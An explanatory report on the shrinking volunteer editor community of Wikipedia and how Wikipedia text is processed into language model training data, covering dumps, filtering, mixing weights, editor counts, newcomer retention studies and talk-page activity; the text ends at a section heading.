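# Shrinking volunteer editor communities and the quality of language model training sources

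## How volunteer-written reference works become training data

Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that anyone may edit, with editions in more than 300 languages. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Unpaid volunteers write and check almost everything on both sites, and free licences let anyone reuse the result, which makes each site a knowledge commons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text, and developers have long included text from both sites. That text changes when volunteers leave or when software starts doing their writing. Whether a model also changes depends on the steps between the sites' text and the trained model.

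### How editors make and keep an article

To add a date to the English Wikipedia article on the 10th Tank Corps, a Red Army unit, an editor opens the page, changes the text and saves. Readers usually see the new version at once. The software keeps every old version, so anyone who thinks the date is wrong can undo the change with a second edit, called a revert.

The date also needs a source. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) lists three core policies that editors follow: represent the significant viewpoints fairly, cite reliable sources, and draw no conclusion that the sources do not draw. An editor who found the date only in a grandfather's unpublished diary cannot use it. The sourcing rule lets readers check articles, but it also means that Wikipedia has the same gaps as the published record. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (Johnson and Lescak,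 2022) notes that good articles are much harder to write in languages with few accessible sources, and editors there may have to rely on outsiders' accounts.

Other volunteers patrol, checking new edits and pages for errors, vandalism and rule-breaking. Software does some of this work. On English Wikipedia, filters block many bad edits before publication, a bot called ClueBot NG fights vandalism automatically, and machine-learning models flag suspicious changes for people to review. Johnson and Lescak point out that smaller editions generally lack such tools. Bots have also written articles, including about 36,000 English entries on towns and other places by 2005, many of which had changed little a decade later.

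Each article has a talk page, where editors discuss changes and argue out disagreements. In this report, "coordination work" means discussion, rule-making and dispute settlement, none of which adds text to articles. A wiki groups its pages by purpose into namespaces, with articles in the main namespace, their discussions in a second and policies in another.

Few people edit Wikipedia. In April 2026 its editions together had about 129 million registered accounts, and some 633,000 of them, roughly one in 200, had made an edit in the previous thirty days. A small core of that group makes most of the edits. An active editor is an account with at least a set number of edits in a month. Counts that set the threshold at one, five or a hundred edits give very different totals, and one can rise while another falls.

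### From the dump into a model

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, regularly publishes dumps, which are downloadable copies of a wiki's content as it stood on one date. Most language model developers start from one of these. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes nearly the whole process of turning Wikipedia into training data. The model's developers used English Wikipedia as it stood in March 2023.

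A dump holds articles in wikitext, the markup that editors type. The wikitext of the tank corps article opens with codes for its short description and its infobox, the panel of key facts beside the text. Developers strip out such codes to get plain prose, and lose some content in the process. Many facts on the page, such as a town's population, are not in the article's wikitext because a template fetches them from elsewhere when the page loads. An older, widely used Wikipedia dataset dropped every table and formula. Penedo's *FineWiki* (2025), a newer copy that the company Hugging Face distributes, starts from the finished web pages and so keeps the tables and the filled-in templates.

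Dataset builders next choose which pages to include. Johnson and Lescak found that nearly all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every article in the main namespace, regardless of quality. A three-sentence entry that nobody has checked is included alongside one that editors have reviewed line by line. Builders usually leave out talk pages, although the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed text, kept them. *FineWiki* also leaves out most reference lists, so a model trained on it gets many claims without the citations that made them acceptable to editors.

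Filtering then removes unusable pages that remain. Olmo 3's developers discarded pages of 25 words or fewer, which were mostly templates and parsing failures. *FineWiki*'s filters remove very short pages without an infobox and, in non-English editions, pages that are mainly in English. After filtering, *FineWiki* has 6,614,655 English articles.

Wikipedia text also enters training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains Wikipedia's own pages and copies of them on other sites. Developers therefore need to remove duplicates from web text. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents and cut them to 38.8 billion with simple quality filters. They then deleted exact copies, near-identical documents, and long passages that recur across documents, in that order, which left 9.7 billion documents. From each cluster of near-identical documents they kept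 the one with the latest crawl date, so a copy of the tank corps article on another website can replace the original if it was crawled later.

Developers must then choose each source's mixing weight, which is how heavily they sample it relative to its size. The weight can be expressed as a number of passes, so a weight of five means that training runs through the source five times. To choose the weights, the Olmo 3 team trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted equations that predict test scores from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted scores. They capped repetition at about four to seven passes.

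The last step is pretraining, in which the model is trained on the corpus the developers have assembled. The model processes this pretraining corpus as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "a tank corps of the Red", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "Army" slightly more probable. One appearance of a sentence changes those numbers very little, so it matters how many times the model trains on it.

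### How much of a recent corpus is Wikipedia

In 2018 English Wikipedia supplied most of the training text for BERT, an early language model from Google, and OpenAI still weighted it heavily for GPT-3 in 2020. Corpora have since grown to trillions of tokens, while the encyclopedia has stayed at a few billion. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a study of small research models, 3.6 billion Wikipedia tokens made up 6% of the corpus, but a comparable quantity is a negligible share of the much larger corpus used for Olmo 3.

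*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) provides a full-scale contrast, with source-by-source accounts for a model called Soofi S.

| Corpus | Tokens in mixture | English Wikipedia's share | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research models (*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*) | 60 billion | 6.0% | under 1 |
| *Olmo 3*, main stage (with Wikibooks) | 5.93 trillion | 0.04% | about 0.7 |
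| Soofi S, first phase (Droste and colleagues) | 23.05 trillion | 0.2% | 5 |
| Soofi S, second phase (Droste and colleagues) | 6.30 trillion | 0.3% | 2 |

The number of times a model trains on a source is more informative here than the source's share of the mixture. Training for Soofi S stopped a little short of the full first-phase mixture, so the model trained on an average English article about six times in all. The same developers gave medium-quality web pages a weight of zero. Olmo 3's main stage used only 4.2 million of the 6.7 million encyclopedic documents available, while its developers repeated code about three times and mathematical web pages more than four times. They reasoned that a small source, even a valuable one, may have little effect at that stage and should be used later in training.

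NVIDIA's developers similarly switched to a mixture of mainly high-quality sources for the last 6% of training, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which gives Wikipedia as its example. Droste and colleagues put Wikipedia's share at 0.6% before the switch and 1.3% after. Wikipedia also has its own category in the training mixture for the larger model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

All these figures are lower bounds, because they exclude copies of Wikipedia in web crawls and text that models have written from Wikipedia articles, which now rivals the original in volume. They also measure how much Wikipedia text a model is exposed to, not how that text affects the model. Measuring the effect would require training a second model without Wikipedia.

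Stack Overflow is harder to trace because question-and-answer threads about code tend to be part of larger collections. One such collection, recovered from Common Crawl, keeps the tutorials and threads around the code and made up 5.6% of Soofi S's first training phase.

For most other models the public cannot check any of this. The leading laboratories no longer publish the mix of data they train on, and even developers who give their models away have grown vaguer. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 releases that offered a model's weights (its internal numbers) with little of the material behind them, none adequately stated which domains the data came from, while three of the 14 more open releases did. Meta named its sources and their proportions for the first Llama model in 2023, but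 only broader categories for later ones. Two other reports give typical breakdowns. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides 23.8 trillion tokens into web, code, science and "other", and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) includes encyclopedias in a row marked "Etc."

### Retrieval

An article can also reach a user after training has ended, through retrieval. If a user asks when the Red Army formed the 10th Tank Corps, the chatbot's software turns the question into a search, fetches the passages that match best, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then answers using the passages and what it learned in training.

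Training and retrieval differ most in delay. A correction to an article can show up in a retrieved answer as soon as the search index or the live page has it, but it enters a model's training only when a developer takes a new dump and trains on it. Vandalism can also reach users faster through retrieval, which leaves patrollers less time to catch a bad edit before a user sees it. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's service for heavy users of its data, supports both uses by offering bulk snapshots and single articles on demand.

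Retrieval cannot help when no one has written the relevant article. Even when a good article exists, the answer may be poor because the search may fetch the wrong passage or the model's output may misrepresent the right one.

### Four kinds of quality

"Quality" covers several things that can change independently, and the studies in later sections mostly measure one at a time. Accuracy is whether statements are true, or at least whether their sources support them. Coverage is which subjects and languages have articles, and how complete those articles are. A wiki that loses its patrollers may keep its coverage for years while its accuracy declines. A bot that creates thousands of entries on villages quickly increases coverage but also gives patrollers thousands more pages to watch.

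Freshness, meaning how closely the text keeps up with the world, depends on the article's age at the time of the dump and the dump's age at the time of training. *FineWiki* uses snapshots from August 2025, but its tank corps article was last edited in July 2023. That gap hardly matters for a closed chapter of military history, though it would for an article about a living politician. Dumps can also stay in use for years. *SwaFlow* (November 2026) trained its models on Olmo 3's corpus, which includes a Wikipedia dump that was by then more than three and a half years old.

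The fourth kind is independence from model-written text, meaning the share of a model's training data that people wrote. Developers reduce it deliberately. The training data described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) include rewrites of Wikipedia pages and synthetic encyclopedia articles. Olmo 3's second training stage contains 3.0 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers based on Wikipedia, more than the 2.5 billion tokens of encyclopedic text in the first stage. Soofi S was trained on a dataset that models had expanded from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles to more than 41 billion words, around 700,000 words per article. The English part of that dataset took up more than twice as much of the first phase's training mixture as English Wikipedia did.

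Such text can be accurate. But an error in one of those 58,698 articles could reappear in thousands of variations, and repeated training on model output may lead to model collapse, in which models lose rare content and variety over several generations.

### Difference-in-differences

Several later sections are about whether AI caused a decline that might have happened anyway. Researchers usually estimate this kind of effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

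Suppose a search engine starts to show AI summaries above its links to one group of Wikipedia articles and leaves a second group alone. Average monthly visits per article, in invented numbers, run like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with summaries | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Articles without | 800 | 720 | −80 |

The second group had no summaries but still lost 80 visits per article, perhaps because of the season or a general drift away from the site. The estimate subtracts that background change from the first group's change: −300 − (−80) = −220 visits per article. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 300 lost visits to the summaries.

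The estimate assumes that, without the summaries, both groups would have changed alike, which researchers call parallel trends. They can check whether the groups moved together before the summaries appeared, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without them. They must also decide whether "alike" means by the same percentage or the same number of visits. The second group lost 10% of its visits. If the first would also have lost 10%, it would have fallen to 900, and the effect is −200. The comparison group must also be unaffected by the summaries. Readers often follow links from one article to another, so if summaries keep them away from the first group, the second loses visits as well, and the estimated effect is too small.

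## English Wikipedia's loss of editors since 2007

The number of accounts making at least five edits a month to English Wikipedia rose steeply after the site opened in 2001 and peaked at 54,510 in March 2007. It had dropped to about 40,000 by 2008 and stayed there until late 2009, according to Wikimedia Foundation figures in ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'*. It then fell more slowly, to about 30,000 at the start of 2014, according to *The Economist*. The number has since levelled off and partly recovered, and the latest monthly figure on Wikipedia's statistics page as of May 2026 was 37,167.

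On these figures, the edition has about a third fewer active editors than at its peak. All of the decline came in the first seven years, long before people could use chatbots instead of reading articles. Some of the recovery since 2014 may come from a change in counting, because the current definition includes edits to redirects, which are pages that only forward readers to another title. The encyclopedia kept growing, and the number of articles per active editor rose from about 30 at the peak to about 190 now.

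### Why published counts differ

Other sources give numbers many times larger, because they set a lower threshold, count over a longer period or include more sites.

| Who counts as an editor | Where | When | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more edits in a month | English Wikipedia | December 2025 | over 5,000 |
| 5 or more edits in a month | English Wikipedia | latest figure in May 2026 | 37,167 |
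| 1 or more edits in 30 days | English Wikipedia | May 2026 | 276,077 |
| 1 or more edits in 30 days | All Wikipedias | May 2026 | 627,969 |
| 1 or more edits in 30 days | All Wikimedia projects | May 2026 | 743,404 |
| 1 or more edits in a year | English Wikipedia | 2024 | 775,435 |

The first and last rows come from Wikipedia's page about its editors, and the others from its statistics page. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) uses the 30-day count for its figure of more than 600,000 active users, 45% of them on the English edition.

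A public dispute in 2009 arose from different thresholds for counting someone as an editor. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that English Wikipedia had lost more than 49,000 editors in the first three months of that year, about ten times the loss a year earlier. The figure came from Felipe Ortega, a researcher in Madrid who counted anyone who had made a single edit. The Foundation responded with the five-edit count, which was stable. Both could be right, because most people who try editing stop almost at once, and their number can fall a long way before the five-edit count changes.

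The count of active users has also become harder to interpret since late 2025, when English Wikipedia began giving each unregistered editor a temporary account instead of identifying them by internet address. The site's automatic count includes these accounts, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Should temp users be counted as registered & active users on Special:Statistics?* explains, but the Foundation's analysts exclude them from their own figures. The automatic 30-day count was 309,329 in December 2025 and about 33,000 lower by May 2026, a drop nearly as large as the total number of people who make five edits a month. A change in how many temporary accounts the software creates could have moved the count over that period even if the number of people editing stayed the same.

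Totals for all Wikimedia projects can also hide changes on Wikipedia. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025), a discussion on the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, analysts noted that the number of new active editors (new accounts with at least five edits in the month) fell 20% across all projects between 2019 and 2024. The trend then seemed to reverse, with 2,113 more in July 2025 than in July 2024. But Wikidata, a database of facts, gained 1,204, and Commons, a library of images and other media, gained 921, so the remaining projects, which include all the Wikipedias, had a combined net loss of 12. In August the two sites gained 1,272 and the overall total rose by only 849, so the remaining projects had a net loss of 423.

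### Fewer registrations and more edits

*Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), the most widely discussed recent warning, argues that Wikimedia is getting more work out of a shrinking group of people. Christophe Henner once chaired the Wikimedia Foundation's board, but this is a personal essay, and he wrote it with help from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. His figures cover all Wikimedia projects, not just English Wikipedia. They leave out bots and unregistered editors and include only part of 2025.

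| Monthly average | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New registrations | 317,000 | 286,000 | 202,000 |
| Edits to content pages | 15.6 million | 21.6 million | 21.4 million |

Registrations fell 36% over the nine years while edits rose 37%. The middle column shows that the two changes mostly happened at different times, which makes Henner's reading less convincing. By 2021, edits had risen 38% and registrations had fallen only 10%. After 2021, registrations fell another 29% and edits hardly changed.

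It is also unclear how much of the extra editing took place on Wikipedia. One reader of the essay objected that people on Wikidata often split a single change into many small edits and use semi-automated tools to make them. The scale of the other projects supports this objection. According to Wikipedia's statistics page, people made 316 million edits across Wikimedia in 2025. Of these, 125 million were on Wikipedias, including 51 million on the English one, so about 60% were on other projects.

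Registrations are also a weak measure of recruitment. English Wikipedia has 52.9 million accounts, but only about 12.4 million people have ever edited it, so a fall in registrations could be mostly accounts that would never have made an edit. Still, the Foundation's better measure, new active editors, fell by 20%, which is consistent with Henner's figure, so recruitment has probably declined since 2019. This has not yet reduced English Wikipedia's five-edit count.

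### Running out of easy articles

An early explanation for the 2007 turning point was that editors had already written the easy articles. Suh, Convertino and colleagues (2009), in *The Singularity Is Not Near*, compared Wikipedia to an animal population in a habitat with limited food. Ecologists often describe such a population with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of articles, r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the largest number the habitat can support. While N is small, growth is close to exponential. As N approaches K, the term in brackets shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop. The comparison also implies more conflict, since editors with fewer unwritten subjects will more often work on the same pages and undo one another's changes.

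Reverts became more common and mainly affected occasional editors. In 2004 other editors undid about 5% of the changes by people who made two to nine edits a month. By October 2008 the share had risen to about 15%, and it was about 25% for people who made one edit a month. The most active editors seldom had their work undone.

The equation fits less well. Logistic growth is fastest when N, the number of articles, is half of K, the limit. Article creation on English Wikipedia peaked in 2006, at more than 580,000 new articles, when the edition had between 1.0 and 1.6 million. That would put the limit at two to three million articles, but the edition now has 7.2 million.

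A looser version, in which the limit keeps rising as the world produces new subjects, survives this test. Seets and colleagues' figures imply that the edition added 1.6 million articles between 2010 and 2015, 1.3 million in the next five years and 1.0 million in the five after that. But this slowdown may also have causes other than a scarcity of subjects. A 2017 trial stopped brand-new accounts from creating articles directly, which would reduce creation however many subjects were left. Plenty of existing articles also need work, since editors have marked about a third of them as stubs, or very short entries. But work that a newcomer can do in ten minutes without a library may have run out.

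### Turning away good-faith newcomers

Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, blamed the decline in editors on measures that Wikipedia had adopted to cope with its popularity. They sampled new accounts from each period of the site's history and had people read the first edits and sort the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people joking around, people who meant well but made mistakes, and people whose edits were good from the start. The researchers then checked who was still editing some months later.

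The share of newcomers who were well-meaning stopped falling in about 2006 and then stayed roughly steady, so a decline in the quality of newcomers does not by itself explain the loss of editors. Other editors reverted well-meaning newcomers more often, increasingly with software that lets a patroller reject an edit with one click, and those who were reverted were less likely to stay. The study also found that Wikipedia's written rules had become harder to change, especially for newer editors.

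The study compared newcomers by the quality of their edits. It did not measure whether editors revert newcomers from underrepresented groups faster than other newcomers, which is the claim Henner cites it for. His footnote describes the finding correctly.

The Foundation's Editor Trends Study (2011) found that nearly 40% of people who joined English Wikipedia before 2005 were still active a year after their first edit, compared with 12–15% of those who joined after 2007. Both percentages exclude people who made fewer than ten edits in all, so retention among everyone who tried editing was lower. *Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* (Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues, 2026) counts a newcomer as retained if they edit at least once 60 days or more after their first edit, so percentages based on that definition cannot be compared with the Foundation's.

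One-click patrolling programs may have kept editor retention low, but they cannot have started its decline. Most of the fall took place between 2005 and 2007, and Huggle, one of the main programs of this kind, only came out in 2008. Stricter patrolling by hand could have started the decline.

It is also hard to tell whether reverts cause newcomers to leave. Newcomers who make clumsy edits are more likely to be reverted, and may also be more likely to lose interest anyway. Grouping newcomers by the quality of their edits accounts for some of this, but not for differences that the edits don't show, such as how much time a person has.

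TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018), in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline"*, repeated the parts of the analysis that they could on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia, whose sites mostly cover games, television and other fan subjects. They again found that newcomers whose work was reverted were less likely to continue, and that rules became harder to change as a wiki aged. This makes it difficult to blame the decline on anything peculiar to English Wikipedia, such as its fame or its patrolling programs. It fits a more general account in which people who have built something together start to protect it.

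That account is consistent with both explanations. As the easy work runs out, newcomers' edits are more likely to change text that someone else cares about, and so more likely to be reverted. A better welcome should keep many more newcomers if they leave mainly because of how others treat them, but only a few more if they leave because there is little they can usefully do.

### Whether fewer editors means worse text

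Henner writes that article quality has risen even as recruitment has fallen, but his only measures of quality are the number of articles and the number of featured articles, which editors have reviewed and given their highest grade. English Wikipedia had 6,879 featured articles in 2026, up from a little over 6,000 in 2022. They made up about 0.1% of all articles, almost the same share as in 2022.

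Other available figures have a similar weakness, since editors assign the labels themselves. A 2022 copy of Wikipedia's statistics page listed the median article as a stub, so at least half were stubs. The 2026 page puts the share at about a third. A real improvement of that size would have required volunteers to expand many hundreds of thousands of short articles in four years. More likely, the two pages count different labels, or editors removed outdated labels.

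Counts of warning tags are just as ambiguous, because a drop could mean that articles had improved or that fewer people were checking them. About 576,000 articles, or 8%, carry at least one "citation needed" tag. Another 92,000 are tagged as having no sources, and 18,000 are tagged because an editor could not find a claim in the cited source.

Outside experts could measure quality independently of the editors by checking a random sample of articles and repeating the check years later. In a well-known comparison that *Nature* ran in 2005, two years before the number of editors peaked, experts found about four inaccuracies in the average Wikipedia science article and about three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s. A single check cannot show a trend, so the evidence for Henner's claim is thin, though the claim may well be right.

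The reverts that drove editors away may also have improved the encyclopedia somewhat. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011) examined 400,000 edits in *Don't Bite the Newbies* and concluded that reverts strongly discourage editors, but lead to more good work than is lost when people leave. The main exception was when a very experienced editor reverted a new one. A site could therefore improve its articles for years while losing editors, and run into trouble only when its experienced editors needed replacing.

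When a community loses editors, those who remain may also contribute less. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China, which cut off many of the people who wrote and read the Chinese edition. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) studied editors in places such as Taiwan and Hong Kong who could still use the site. These editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, and those who seemed to value the social side of editing most cut back the most. Some economic theories predict the opposite, that people contribute more to a shared good when fewer others do.

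The number of active editors on English Wikipedia stabilised, which is not what we would expect if each departure made further departures more likely, as the Chinese case suggests. The Chinese block was more sudden, removing a large part of the community at once, and it also removed readers. We therefore cannot tell from Zhang and Zhu's result whether the remaining editors missed their colleagues or their audience, a distinction that matters now that AI summaries may be taking readers away.

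English Wikipedia's most active group of editors appears to have held up best. In 2014, about 10% of accounts with five or more monthly edits made over a hundred. Recently the share was 13% or more, or over 5,000 of 37,167 accounts. This helps explain how the edition has kept working with fewer people, but it also means that losing a few hundred of these very active editors would do more harm than their share of the total suggests.

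### Errors that a dump preserves

The anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared those periods with normal ones and found that bad edits took almost twice as long to revert without the bot. People and other programs eventually cleaned up the damage, so the same articles would have shown little difference months later.

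A Wikipedia dump includes every error that nobody has fixed by the time it is taken. The number of bad edits in it is roughly the rate at which people make them multiplied by the average time each one lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vandals make 200 damaging edits an hour and each lasts an hour on average. A dump will then contain about 200 of them. If the average rises to two hours, the dump will contain about 400, even though editors eventually correct every one. Errors in the March 2023 dump used for Olmo 3 remain there even if editors fixed them on Wikipedia that April.

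Obvious vandalism is a small part of the problem because most of it lasts only briefly. A wrong date that survives for five years appears in every dump taken in that time, so it adds as much to the average number of errors per dump as tens of thousands of errors that each last an hour. ClueBot NG looks for signs of vandalism and would rarely catch a plausible wrong date, so someone has to read the article and know or check the correct one.

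The median Wikipedia article gets about one view a week, according to Wikipedia's statistics page. Editors tend to focus on the articles people read, and more popular articles are generally better. Most training datasets include every article, so a rarely read article appears in them as often as a famous one, although far fewer people have checked it. If a loss of editors makes the text worse, the damage is likely to be greatest in these rarely read articles, and neither the number of featured articles nor the speed of vandalism repair would reveal it.

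### Attempts to keep newcomers

Randomised experiments offer the best test of whether a better welcome keeps new editors. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) randomly selected some of about 4,000 promising newcomers to the German Wikipedia to receive an award. The award was a badge and a mention on a public list, with no value outside the site. It raised the share of newcomers still active in the following month by 20%, and a difference remained a year later. That is a large effect for an award that costs almost nothing. But the experiment covered only newcomers who had already done enough to deserve an award, which excludes people who leave after one reverted edit.

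English Wikipedia's Teahouse, a page where experienced volunteers answer beginners' questions, reaches people earlier by having a bot invite new accounts. *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018) compared invited newcomers with similar ones who were not invited. The invited group stayed at a higher rate in both the short and long term, whether they had made few edits or many.

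Teaching people the rules has worked less well. Narayan, Orlowitz and colleagues (2017) tested *The Wikipedia Adventure*, a tutorial in the form of a game. People who played it liked it very much, but neither playing it nor being invited to play affected how much people contributed over the next 180 days.

The Foundation has mostly tried to give newcomers manageable tasks. Its Newcomer Homepage suggests easy edits and offers a mentor. Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues tested the homepage in a controlled experiment on 27 non-English Wikipedias (*Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage*, 2023) and found modest gains that depended on a newcomer's circumstances.

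These results suggest that personal contact and recognition keep some newcomers editing, which supports the view that how newcomers are treated affects whether they stay. None of the gains comes close to restoring retention to its level before 2005.

In *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*, Datta lists the Foundation's current projects for contributors, including suggestions that appear while someone edits, guidance for people writing a first article, and a single home page for newcomers and moderators. Most of the projects' targets give a direction but no amount. For example, the guidance will count as a success if articles written with it are more likely than others to avoid deletion. That comparison could mislead unless the Foundation decides at random who gets the guidance, because people who choose to follow instructions may write better articles anyway.

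Any gain in retention would have to make up for the fall in recruitment. Gallus's award raised retention by 20% for a month among selected newcomers. If every Wikimedia project matched that increase but new registrations stayed 36% below their 2016 level, the projects would still keep about 23% fewer newcomers than in 2016.

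## Talk pages and whether models are trained on them

Editors settle much of an article's content on its talk page, but most training data excludes talk pages. These pages may include wording that editors removed from the article, sources they rejected and the reasons they gave.

### A dispute over the Japan article

In November 2019 two editors of English Wikipedia's article on Japan were undoing each other's changes. Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues (2020) reproduce part of the argument in *WAC*, a collection of Wikipedia conversations for research on online abuse. One, signing as Moe, complained that the other, Edgar, was deleting sections that people had added to make the article more comprehensive. Edgar replied an hour later that the older version had been stable for longer and had once been a featured article. Moe answered within minutes that Edgar should ask the other editors first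 and get a consensus. Ten hours later a third editor asked them both to repair a rugby link when they had finished, because their reverts had undone an earlier fix.

None of this appears in the article. A model trained on the article alone gets only the version that was live on the day of the dump. Edgar defended the deletions by citing stability and past status, and did not claim that the deleted sections were wrong. A fact's absence from an article is therefore weak evidence that editors thought it was false.

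Rejected sources are even harder to identify from an article, because its reference list names only the sources that editors accepted. When editors argue repeatedly about whether to trust an outlet, they record the outcome on an English Wikipedia page called Perennial Sources, which Johnson and colleagues describe as reflecting consensus from long discussions. That page is in the project namespace, along with policies and debates about deleting articles. *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (2025) gives the example of a deletion debate in which an editor suggested saving the entry "Beast Poetry" by turning it into an article about a book, and the entry stayed.

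The software treats a talk page like any other wiki page. Editors sign their comments and indent replies by convention, and anyone can change or delete anyone else's comment. The *WikiConv* dataset (Hua et al., 2018) reconstructs the full record of conversations from every saved version of every talk page. The English portion covers 24 million talk pages and 91 million conversations up to July 2018. Of the 212 million actions in those conversations, 24% deleted a comment or heading and 13% changed one. A dump of current pages omits most of that activity.

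### Checking a 25-year count

Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) measured how this work changed on English Wikipedia between January 2001 and July 2025. They compared five namespaces: articles, article talk, user talk (where editors write to one another), project pages (policies, guidelines and formal requests for comment) and project talk. Several of their figures look wrong and are worth checking before anyone uses the results.

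The study reports a total of 18.2 billion edits. English Wikipedia received about 51 million edits in 2025, and the study's results put article editing at a little under half its peak. Even if every year since 2001 had matched that peak, the total would be below 3 billion. The study also excluded 233 million edits by unregistered people, described as 1.28% of the data, but they would be about 8% of 3 billion edits. The percentage changes are still sound if the surplus consists of duplicates spread evenly over the data, but not if some months or namespaces have more duplicates than others.

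The authors also write that they based the percentage changes on the logarithm of the edit count plus one. Taken literally, this can't be right. The natural logarithm of 5 million is about 15.4, and reducing it by 55% would mean a fall from 5 million edits a month to about 1,000. More likely they subtracted one logarithm from another and converted the result back, which gives an ordinary percentage.

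A third problem is that the data stop on 21 July 2025 and the paper does not name the months it compares. If the last month is July, it compares three weeks of editing with a full month at the peak, which exaggerates every decline.

### Fewer people in every namespace

With those reservations, the table shows how far edits and editors have fallen from their peaks. An editor here appears to be any registered account that made at least one edit in the namespace that month. The last column is calculated from the other two and is rough, because edits and editors may have peaked at different times.

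| Namespace | Monthly edits | Monthly editors | Edits per editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | −55% | −69% | +44% |
| Article talk | −45% | −75% | +118% |
| User talk | −77% | −73% | −14% |
| Project pages | −68% | −70% | +7% |
| Project talk | −78% | −78% | +2% |

The number of article editors fell about twice as steeply as the number of accounts with five or more monthly edits, which fell by roughly a third. Part of the gap may come from the short final month. People who edit only once or twice a month may also have left in larger numbers.

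Reeves and colleagues conclude that a dedicated core of editors has partly made up for those who left. The table supports this for article talk, where each remaining editor makes more than twice as many edits as before. It gives little support for this conclusion on project pages and project talk, where edits have fallen almost exactly in line with the number of editors. Editors make and revise the rules on these pages, so rule-making has lost more activity than the discussion of individual articles.

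The share of edits by the most active 1% of editors grew in every namespace except project pages. That 1% is also a much smaller group than before, because the number of editors fell by roughly 70% or more. Bots could explain some of the increase in share. A Wikipedia category listed 2,164 bots, but the authors could match only 1,710 to accounts, and any bot they failed to filter out would probably rank among the most active accounts.

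The decline matters for articles if discussion improves them. Reeves and colleagues review earlier studies that link active talk pages to better articles, although Crowston and Rezgui (2020) found a larger benefit when editors built on one another's text. Some discussion may also have moved elsewhere. Johnson and Lescak note that certain Wikipedia communities coordinate through Facebook groups, mailing lists or Telegram. Any discussion that has moved there is missing from the dumps, and nobody knows how much English-language discussion this includes.

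### Less movement between kinds of page

The study also looked at editing sessions, defined as runs of edits by one account with no gap longer than an hour. One measure is the chance that an editor's next edit is in the same namespace as the last. It peaked at 0.89 in November 2024 but drops to about 0.6 at least once a year, usually for a single month and with no regular pattern. These sudden drops look more like a fault in the data than a change in how people edit.

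Suppose a wiki has only two kinds of page, and an editor stays on the same kind with probability p at each edit. The influence of the starting page is then multiplied by 2p − 1 with every edit. If p is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.2, and only 4% of the influence remains after two edits. If p is 0.89, the multiplier is 0.78, and more than a quarter of the influence remains after five edits.

For the real wiki, the authors report that this "mixing time" rose from under two to over five. They give the unit as months, but their definition counts edits, and only edits make sense here. Movement between namespaces was fairly stable from 2006 to 2019, increased briefly at the start of the pandemic and has fallen since. Editors are now less likely to switch between writing articles and debating policy in the same sitting.

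Other session figures are harder to believe. According to the study, 85% of sessions in 2011 included an edit to an article talk page, compared with 65% in 2025. For project talk, the share fell from 67% to 25%. But the study also reports that no more than about 10% of active editors used article talk pages. That is compatible with the 2011 figure only if those editors accounted for at least 85% of all sessions that year and edited a talk page in nearly every one. The direction of change agrees with the edit counts, but the levels are doubtful.

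### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Reeves and colleagues used difference-in-differences to test whether discussion changed afterwards, with articles as the comparison group and December 2022 as the first affected month. (Their introduction gives a different release date, 31 October, but the analysis uses the right one.)

Relative to articles, edits fell by 22% on project pages and 25% on project talk, and rose by 11% on article talk. The number of editors fell by 13% on project pages, 21% on project talk and 8% on article talk. The number of people using article talk in their first month on the site rose by 44%. The paper describes these changes as an immediate shock. A second model, of month-to-month changes, showed no lasting shift in the trend of edits or editors in any namespace.

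The shock may be an artefact of the method. As published, the first model fits one shared trend to all five namespaces and a separate jump for each in December 2022. But project talk had been shrinking relative to articles for more than a decade, so its average relative to articles would be lower after 2022 than before even if nothing had happened that December. The method requires parallel trends, and the study's long-run results show that the trends were not parallel. The model includes some unspecified control variables that might correct for this, but the paper doesn't show that they do.

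The finding of no lasting change avoids that problem because it compares rates of change, but it is still weak evidence. Monthly changes are noisy, the model accounts for only about a tenth of their variation, and the data cover less than three years after the release, so the analysis could easily miss a modest effect. It would also miss an effect that reduced article editing and discussion equally, because articles are the comparison group.

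### Why most datasets keep only articles
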